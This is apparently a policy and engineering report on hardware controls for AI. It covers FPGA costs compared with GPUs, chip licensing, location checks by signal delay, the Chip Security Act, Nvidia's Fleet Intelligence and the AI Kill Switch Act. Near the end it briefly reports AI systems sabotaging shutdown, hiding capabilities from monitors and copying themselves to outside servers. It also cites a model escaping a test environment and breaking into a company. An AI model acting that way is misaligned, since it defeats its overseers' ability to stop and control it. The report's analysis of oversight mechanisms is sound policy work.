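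Refusing to sign is an easier abuse. A regulator could stop renewing the licences for a company's chips because the company's chatbot criticises the government. It wouldn't have to send police or publish an order, and the company might at first think its network connection had failed. With daily licences, the chips would stop within a day, while a court case could take months. A two-of-three rule would let the other two parties overrule a hostile regulator, unless one of them sided with it.

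O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could also use hardware controls for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activities. They call for rules about who may see and act on the information. Petrie's countermeasures deal with stolen keys, destroyed keys and broken networks, but not with an authority that misuses its own valid keys. A law could require the authority to give written reasons whenever it refuses a licence, and let a court order it to issue one. But a court has no such power over an authority in another country, and without that authority's signature the chips would stay off.

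## What would it cost to run AI on reprogrammable chips?

An authority that held the signing keys for a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA) could replace the circuits that run a neural network, which nobody can do on a GPU. This would matter only if operators ran much of their AI on FPGAs. Few do, because fixed circuits do the same arithmetic with less silicon, time and energy.

### Why a rewritable circuit needs more silicon

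An ASIC designer can make an AND gate from six transistors. On an FPGA, the gate occupies a lookup table, which on many modern chips has six inputs and therefore stores 64 bits. At six transistors per bit, the storage takes 384 transistors, and the table also needs a circuit to select the right bit. One table can replace several gates, so the overhead is usually much smaller than this 64-fold difference.

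The wiring takes even more room. On an ASIC, a wire runs straight from one gate to the next, while on an FPGA it passes through programmable switches, each with its own memory to store its setting. Any one design leaves most of these switches unused. Kuon and Rose modelled an older Xilinx FPGA and calculated that the lookup tables and one-bit registers filled only 3.4% of the area. If an ASIC needed only that 3.4%, the FPGA would be about 29 times as large (1 ÷ 0.034).

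Every switch also delays the signal. According to *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025), signals on an FPGA often spend two to five times as long in the wiring as in the logic. A path with 1 nanosecond of logic would take 3 to 6 nanoseconds in total, which limits the clock to about 170 to 330 MHz. GPUs run at well over 1,000 MHz. The wiring also uses more energy, because each change from 0 to 1 charges the whole wire and the switches attached to it.

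### The gap between FPGAs and ASICs

For their 2007 study, Kuon and Rose implemented the same circuits on an Altera FPGA and as ASICs, using similar 90 nm manufacturing processes. On average, the FPGA versions compared with the ASICs as follows:

| What the circuit used | Area | Delay | Power for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose logic only | 35 times | 3.4 times | 14 times |
| Logic and ready-made multipliers | 25 times | 3.5 times | 12 times |
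| Logic, multipliers and ready-made memory | 18 times | 3.0 times | 7.1 times |

The delays are for the fastest FPGAs of that model. Circuits on the slowest ones took 4.1 to 4.8 times as long as the ASICs.

Kuon and Rose estimated that a design that used every ready-made block on the chip would need only about 4.7 times the area. The blocks did little to increase speed because signals still had to cross the programmable wiring to reach them.

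Neural networks suit these blocks well because they consist mostly of multiplication and addition. *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure* (Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz, 2018) compared three accelerator designs for image-recognition networks on an Intel FPGA and as ASICs. The FPGA versions took up 8.7 times the area on average and ran 2.8 to 6.3 times slower. Multiplying the two gaps gives 24 to 55 times as much silicon for the same work. The area gap was largest for the grid of multipliers, which was 13 to 31 times as large on the FPGA. The paper recommended adding more arithmetic blocks and making them better at multiplying small numbers.

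AMD and Altera now sell FPGAs with blocks designed for neural-network arithmetic. These blocks narrow the gap with non-reprogrammable chips because more of the circuitry is set permanently at the factory.

### Language models on FPGAs

GPUs use some of their silicon to fetch and decode instructions. An ASIC built for one task can leave that circuitry out, so an FPGA has a better chance against a GPU than against an ASIC. Three recent studies compare FPGAs with GPUs on language models. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cruella*, tested an accelerator from HyperAccel, the South Korean company where most of them work. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LUT-LLM*, replaced most of the multiplications with lookups in stored tables. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) ran a language model of its own design. In all three studies, the chips generated text for one user at a time.

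| Study | Model and number format | Chips compared | Speed | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, with 4-bit numbers for most weights and 16-bit for the rest | AMD U55C and Nvidia A40 | FPGA 36.8 tokens per second, GPU about 77 | FPGA 1.8 joules. Across all models tested, the GPU used 1.75 times as much as the FPGA on average |
| He and colleagues | Qwen 3 1.7B, with tables on the FPGA and 8-bit numbers on the GPU | AMD V80 and Nvidia A100 | FPGA 1.21 times as fast | GPU at least 3 times as much as the FPGA |
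| *SymbolicLight V2* | Its own model, with integers on the FPGA and 32-bit numbers on the GPU | An FPGA card and Nvidia RTX 5090 | FPGA 643 tokens per second, GPU 407 | FPGA 0.044 joules, GPU 0.403 |

For comparison, the makers of the H200 GPU and the hardwired HC1 claim about 230 and 17,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B.

The A40 beat HyperAccel's FPGA mainly because of memory. To produce a token for one user, a chip has to read nearly all the model's weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means reading 6.73 gigabytes per token. The FPGA's memory can deliver at most 460 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 68 tokens per second. The FPGA reached 54% of that. It spent over a quarter of its time on other work, such as choosing the next token, while the memory sat idle. The A40's memory is 1.5 times as fast, and the GPU made better use of it.

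The FPGA's energy advantage shrank with longer texts. With about 500 tokens of earlier text, the GPU used 1.75 times as much energy per token as the FPGA, but with 16,000 it used only 1.18 times as much. These figures cover only the cards, not their servers. A slower card keeps its server running longer for each token, so the whole system would save less.

HyperAccel's test also shows how much speed an operator can gain from a new bitstream. The test used a 4-bit format introduced in 2023, after both chips were designed. Yang and colleagues gave the FPGA new circuits for this format, which made text generation up to 1.87 times as fast as with 16-bit weights. The A40's circuits can't be changed, so its software unpacked the same 4-bit weights into 16-bit numbers, but the A40 was still faster than the FPGA.

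He et al. worked around the FPGA's shortage of multipliers by having the chip look up results in a table instead of multiplying. Their method rounds each pair of inputs to the nearest of 64 standard pairs, and each pair of weights to the nearest of 16. The table holds precomputed results for all 64 × 16 = 1,024 combinations. For example, inputs of 6 and 3 might be rounded to 6 and 2. With weights of 1 and 3, the table then gives 6 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 12, although the exact answer is 15. The researchers retrained the model to tolerate such errors.

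They estimate that with a model of 32 billion weights, their FPGA would still be 1.2 times as fast as an A100 using 8-bit numbers, but only 0.8 times as fast as one using 4-bit numbers. They acknowledge that a well-tuned A100 is 2 to 6.4 times as fast as the best earlier FPGA designs, with similar or better energy efficiency. Jason Cong, a member of the team, has a financial interest in AMD, which makes the FPGA.

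The ninefold energy saving in *SymbolicLight V2* is the least convincing of the three results. The GPU was using 32-bit arithmetic, which uses far more energy than integer arithmetic, and *SymbolicLight V2* acknowledges that this was not the GPU's most energy-efficient setting. Also, no one had calibrated the power sensors on the two cards against each other.

### Why developers train large models on other chips

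Companies that run chatbots usually process many conversations together. The chip can then use each weight it reads for several conversations, which favours chips that can do a lot of arithmetic quickly.

According to He and colleagues, the V80 can do 25 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 819 gigabytes per second, or about 30 operations for each byte it reads. Each 8-bit weight takes two operations per conversation, a multiplication and an addition, so the V80 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 15 simultaneous conversations. An A100, with 624 trillion operations and 2,000 gigabytes per second, reaches its limit at about 156. The A100's hardware is 2.4 times as fast for a single user, when memory speed is the limit, and 25 times as fast for many simultaneous users, when arithmetic is the limit.

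The FPGA does worse at training because training normally needs 16-bit numbers or larger. The V80 can perform 5.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for the A100. If both chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, training Llama 3.1 8B in a year would take about 180 A100s or 10,500 V80s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 1.5 million V80s a year, even if they lost no time exchanging data.

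FPGAs do better when they have to process a single stream of data quickly. Urías Jiménez describes a railway inspection system in which an FPGA examines 60 pictures of the track per second, taking less than 17 milliseconds for each. The FPGA was 1.39 times as energy-efficient as a GPU. If a GPU could handle a hundred cameras, the extra capacity would go unused on a train with one. Antunes and Podobas point out that on spacecraft, the power a GPU draws also becomes heat that is hard to get rid of.

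FPGAs also make sense for products that sell in small numbers. *A Quarter of a Century of Neuromorphic Architectures on FPGAs* (2025) estimates that creating an ASIC costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as buying a comparable FPGA. If the FPGA costs $8,000, that is $0.8 million to $8 million, so the FPGA is cheaper for anyone who needs fewer than about 100 to 1,000 chips. For an advanced manufacturing process, the masks alone cost tens of millions of dollars, which would raise the break-even point to several thousand chips.

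### What share of AI computing FPGAs supply

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google's and Amazon's ASICs provide much of the rest. Epoch AI also counts AMD's GPUs and Huawei's AI chips, but not FPGAs. FPGAs' share is probably too small to change the totals, though nobody seems to have measured it.

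The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips could do as much work as 15 million H100s. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 80 times as many as a V80. If a million V80s were running AI, they would equal 12,500 H100s, or 0.08% of the total. Their share would be about 1.6% if measured by memory speed, which matters more for serving one user at a time. Both shares are rough upper limits, because a million V80s is a generous assumption.

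If FPGAs supply a share s of capacity and an authority can control a fraction c of them, it can affect at most

c × s

of all AI computing. With s = 0.08% and control over half the FPGAs, that is 0.04%. Even perfect control over every FPGA could not exceed 0.08%. A control in all of Nvidia's chips could reach over 60%.

The share is likely to fall further. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its ASICs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Matching that quarter's shipments would take 160 million V80s.

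Epoch AI's figures cover only data centres, so they exclude FPGAs in factory cameras, vehicles and satellites. Controlling those chips could matter a good deal to the safety of a particular factory or vehicle, but it would not affect the large language models that most proposals for controlling AI hardware address.

### Moving a data centre to FPGAs

An authority could try to raise s by making operators switch to FPGAs. Suppose an operator has 1,000 A100s, which draw up to 300 watts each, and wants to do the same work with V80s, which draw up to 190. The number of V80s is

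N = 1,000 × (A100 speed ÷ V80 speed)

and the answer depends on what limits the speed:

| Work | V80s needed | Maximum power, compared with 0.3 MW for the A100s |
|---|---|---|
| A 1.7-billion-weight model, one user per chip, with the lookup-table design | 830 | 0.16 MW |
| Work limited by memory speed | 2,400 | 0.46 MW |
| Work limited by 8-bit arithmetic, such as a busy chatbot | 25,000 | 4.7 MW |
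| Work limited by 16-bit arithmetic, such as training | 59,000 | 11 MW |

The first row uses the speed that He and colleagues measured. The other rows use the chips' maximum speeds, assume that the FPGAs share the work perfectly, and leave out servers and cooling.

*SpeedLLM* (2025) gives approximate prices of $17,000 for an A100 and $8,000 for the U280, an older AMD FPGA card. If a V80 cost as much as a U280, the FPGAs for the busy chatbot would cost $200 million, compared with $17 million for the GPUs. Running the FPGAs constantly at maximum power would also add about $3 million a year to the electricity bill, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

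Worldwide, moving even a tenth of the 15 million H100-equivalents to FPGAs would take 120 million V80s if arithmetic throughput were the bottleneck. They would draw up to 23 gigawatts, whereas Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips it tracked needed a little over 10.

### Engineering and testing

An operator can usually move a language model from one GPU to another by installing different software. For an FPGA, someone also has to design the circuits or adapt an existing design. If ten engineers spent a year on this at $200,000 each, the work would cost $2 million. That would add $80 to the cost of each card in a fleet of 25,000, or $20,000 in a fleet of 100, which is more than twice the price of the card.

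A new design may not fit on the chip. When Yang and colleagues added the circuits for 4-bit weights, the routing software could no longer connect everything, and they had to halve the width of a unit that does jobs such as scaling results between layers. The 4-bit build used 64% more of the chip's arithmetic blocks than a build that handled only 16-bit numbers. An authority that wanted to add guard logic to a full FPGA could face the same problem and might have to slow the accelerator to make room.

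A circuit that suits one model can also be a poor fit for the next. The A40 was 2.1 times as fast as HyperAccel's FPGA on Llama 3.1 8B, but 3 times as fast on OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. The gpt-oss model chooses each token from a list of about 200,000, and this step took a third of the FPGA's time per token.

After moving a model from a GPU to an FPGA, the operator would have to test it again because its answers may have changed. The lookup tables in He and colleagues' design lowered Qwen 3's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 33.1% to 30.8%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 80.9% to 76.5%. He and colleagues did not test whether the model still refused harmful requests, so a developer who had checked that on a GPU could not assume the FPGA version would behave the same way.

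Yang and colleagues' design changes the model much less. When the researchers compared its arithmetic with exact results, 99.99% of the outputs were within the normal rounding error for 16-bit numbers. The model's ability to predict text worsened by at most 0.7%, beyond the decline caused by using 4-bit weights. An operator might accept a shorter set of safety tests for a change that small, but would need to repeat the comparison whenever a new bitstream altered the arithmetic.

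### Time to replace the chips in use

Putting controls into fixed-circuit accelerators avoids most of these costs but takes longer to start. In April 2026, Ansari gave a timetable for the least developed mechanisms, such as on-chip meters and built-in enforcement. It uses an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. If development had begun that month, the chips would become widespread between October 2031 and April 2034.

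FPGAs are already on sale, so an operator could avoid developing a new chip. But manufacturers would have to make far more FPGAs than current demand requires, and the factories that could make them are busy making GPUs and ASICs.

Long-term contracts slow the replacement of old chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under such contracts, so the chips stay in use for years. But the industry's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022, so old chips soon become a small share of it. If that growth continued and nobody retired any chips, those made before the controls arrived would provide 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two.

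But the old chips would be as powerful as before. If 15 million H100-equivalents lacked controls, 1% of them, working together at 40% of their maximum speed, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 19 days. A control on new chips could soon cover most chatbot traffic and still leave a determined developer with plenty of uncontrolled hardware. Ansari adds that the opportunity may be gone before the wait is over, because controls of this kind depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and that may not last.

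### Who would pay

An operator that moved to FPGAs for public safety would bear nearly all the cost of a benefit shared by everyone. Its competitors could keep their GPUs and charge less. In the busy chatbot example, the difference is $183 million, which no large company is likely to pay voluntarily.

A government could require every operator in the country to switch, which would remove the disadvantage against domestic competitors but not foreign ones. It would have few companies to deal with. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. These companies could absorb some of the cost and would pass part of it on to customers. They could also lobby hard against the rule or build their next data centres elsewhere.

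Subsidies would be a poor use of public money while cheaper controls are available. Petrie and Aarne's whole programme for a guard on the network card would cost $10 million to $100 million, less than moving the work of those 1,000 GPUs to reprogrammable chips.

Some operators might choose FPGAs for their own reasons. A hospital running a small model for one patient at a time might save electricity, and a satellite company might need to change the circuits after launch. Such buyers want to be able to load a new design when they need one. If a regulator had to approve and sign every bitstream, HyperAccel's customers might wait months for the circuits that made text generation 1.87 times as fast, while the owner of an A40 GPU could install new software the same day.

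## What do laws and chipmakers provide for today?

US law limits who may buy advanced AI chips, but it does not yet require the chips to have location verification or a way to be switched off. The Chip Security Act, which was close to becoming law in early December 2026, would introduce checks for smuggling but would not let anyone disable a chip. Some members of Congress want to go further, and Nvidia has begun to impose tracking on some of its customers.

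| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force since October 2022, with further restrictions announced in November 2026 | Limit who may buy advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass | Check exported chips for smuggling |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Optional at first; on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said some foreign cloud companies must use it | Report which chips a customer has and where they are |
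| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Make large developers able to stop their models |
| Representative Foster's licensing bill | Planned for 2027 | Make advanced chips need a licence to run |

Existing export controls apply mainly to sales. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the Commerce Department said on 17 November that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies had used rented computing power to train AI models. Such a rule can keep chips out of a country, but it has no effect on chips that smugglers have already moved.

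### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first Senate version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would have required location checks within 180 days, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A House committee later approved a revised version 42–0, according to The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding the act to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

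Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed to add the act to the defence bill, and that the act had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The final wording was not yet public, so some details of the June version may have changed.

Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. The department could accept any of these:

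- regular inspections or stock counts at the customer's site
- statements from a US company, or another trusted one, that it still controls all the chips
- a location check by signal
- another method that gives similar confidence

A company might therefore comply without changing anything on the chip. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require reports when a check fails.

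The June text does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It does not ban these features either, so a chipmaker could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and the department would keep its other legal powers. The 2025 Senate bill had directed officials to study ways of modifying how chips function after export, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the bill, points out. The studies in the June text are about preventing tampering and unauthorised use.

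If the president signs the act in December 2026, the first requirement would be due by December 2027 and the first study of stronger mechanisms a year later. The department could then take two more years, until the end of 2030, to require those mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises these delays and the word "periodic" in the act's inspection clause. An operator who knows the date of an inspection can bring smuggled chips back for the day. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about predictable inspections is sound, and the department could address it in its regulations.

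### Which chips the act covers

The act covers data-centre chips and computers in certain export-control categories, chiefly 3A090 and 4A090. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches, and does not apply to chips inside the United States. It also does not seem to apply to chips already installed abroad, unless someone re-exports them or transfers them to a new user.

The export rule that revised category 3A090 (Federal Register, 2023) does not name FPGAs, but it lists field-programmable devices among the kinds of chip the category can cover. Only fast ones are covered. A processor's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and a processor that scores below 1,600 is outside the category.

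With 8-bit operations, an H100 scores about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. AMD's V80, the FPGA in the lookup-table study, scores 25 × 8 = 200 and would have to be eight times as fast to reach the lowest threshold. The FPGA in the bottle camera would be exempt whatever its score, because it is not for a data centre.

### Estimating location from signal delay

To check a chip's location by signal, a server at a known place sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

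d = 150 km × t

where t is the round trip in milliseconds. Light in optical fibre travels about two-thirds as fast, which reduces the limit to about 100 km × t. A cautious inspector would use the larger figure, since radio links are almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, about 2,000 km from the nearest part of China. If a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km and can't be in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes most of China. Smugglers may have moved the chip, or the network may just be slow.

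The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam. The chip might take longer than that to produce its signature.

Critics cited by CSIS expect smugglers to deceive the servers with VPNs, proxies or artificial delays. These tricks slow the reply, so they can make a chip look further away than it is but not closer. To make it look closer, a smuggler would need a machine near the server that could sign with the chip's private key. That is possible if someone extracts the key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with server processors.

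Chips may also fail to reply for ordinary reasons. CSIS notes that AI chips have no network connection of their own, that some data centres are deliberately offline, and that large cloud companies leave some chips idle. An authority that treated every chip that didn't reply as stolen would accuse many honest owners. Those chips would still need to be inspected.

The cost is small. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, the 500-server network would cost $12.50 per chip a year. According to the news site Infobae, CSET concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest of the act's options.

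A chip's location is weak evidence of how it is being used. CSIS observes that an American university or a Chinese military contractor could remotely rent the same chip in Singapore. Another pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has software that can estimate a GPU's location using the GPU's confidential-computing features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, described the software before its release as an optional program that customers install to monitor the condition and inventory of their GPUs. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking into older generations.

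Nvidia introduced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would make the tool compulsory for foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI, and that the results would be available for Commerce Department audits. Three days later, chief executive Jensen Huang testified in the Senate about chips that had reached China. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

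No law requires this condition, so Nvidia could relax it later. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if each were as powerful as two H100s, 100,000 GPUs would make up only a little over 1% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI counted in January.

Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a monitoring tool with no function for switching GPUs off. If a customer stopped running it, Nvidia could refuse to sell them more chips, but the chips they already had would keep working.

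### Objections from industry and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this assurance in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm it.

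Nvidia has since told customers to use software that does much of what the association doubted could be done. This supports Foster's claim, which would be weak evidence on its own because he wants the act to pass. The remaining technical questions are about offline data centres and owners who cheat.

Critics of the 2025 bill also thought its 180-day deadline was far too short, because a major change to a chip design usually takes two to three years. The June version allows a year and does not direct the department to require new hardware for location checks, which addresses most of that complaint.

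Nvidia has objected more strongly to kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He accepted features like those for finding a lost phone, because they are optional software that the user controls. However, Nvidia now requires some cloud companies to use software that was previously optional.

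Reber's argument is strongest against a switch that turns chips off on command. It is weaker against a licence system such as Petrie's, where a thief cannot use a stolen key to stop chips.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that tracking chips also creates security risks. American companies and government agencies use the same chip models as foreign customers, so a flaw in the tracking mechanism could reveal the location of chips in sensitive places or let attackers disable them. Supporters reply that location checks only produce a signal for investigators and do not collect users' data or slow the chip. TRT World cites security specialists who think the checks can be made safe. Signing a reply to a nonce requires much less access to a chip than shutting it down, but any added firmware can have bugs.

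In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by US experts that someone could track such chips or disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor.

CSIS expects Beijing to present even limited tracking as American overreach, and fears that buyers elsewhere will turn to other suppliers. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip whose keys the US government wanted to access. Foreign companies responded by advertising products without it.

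The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, and the June version lets the Commerce Department waive the rules if they burden US companies too much. This is unlikely to reassure a government that suspects Nvidia's closed firmware contains a hidden control.

### Proposals that go further

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, the bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before it could connect. An authority could then stop a smuggled chip by withholding its next licence, which it could not do under the Chip Security Act. The announcement does not specify who would issue the licences, how long they would last or whether chips already in use would need them.

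The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would place no duty on chipmakers. A company could comply with ordinary software, such as a command that ends the model's program on every server.

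The act would cover a company that offers a system to others through an online service or something similar, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and brought in at least $500 million in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to act after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include some events that may have harmed nobody yet, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown or hiding a capability from its monitors. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says that officials would have no access to the company's servers and no switch of their own. The company would carry out the order, and officials would check afterwards that it had.

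An appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order. Disobeying it could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company whose model earned more than that might lose more money by obeying than by paying, though the Attorney General could also sue it.

The argument for the act is that no law now guarantees that developers can stop their own systems. In its announcement, Rep. Ted Lieu's office cited the OpenAI model that escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The act excludes incidents during structured testing, so lawyers could dispute whether it would have covered that attack. In August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the act before the end of the year.

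Unlike a chip licence, a developer's switch can stop one model without disturbing the hospital software on the same chips, but it does not affect copies of the weights elsewhere. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the act, mentions tests in which advanced models tried to copy themselves to outside servers. Foster's licences could stop such a copy if it was on a chip that needed a licence and the authority knew which chip.

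### Reprogrammable circuits

None of these laws, bills or products uses reprogrammable circuits for control. Fleet Intelligence is software, the AI Kill Switch Act leaves the method to developers, and Foster has not said what kind of circuit would check his licences. Lattice and others sell security FPGAs for server boards, but these are for the use of the server's owner, who normally chooses the keys.

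The Chip Security Act would allow an FPGA guard in principle, because its definition of a security mechanism includes hardware and the Commerce Department could approve methods the Act does not list. But chipmakers would have little reason to offer one, because they would have to add a part to every board and protect the signing keys for years, when the department might accept a software update or an inspector's visit instead.
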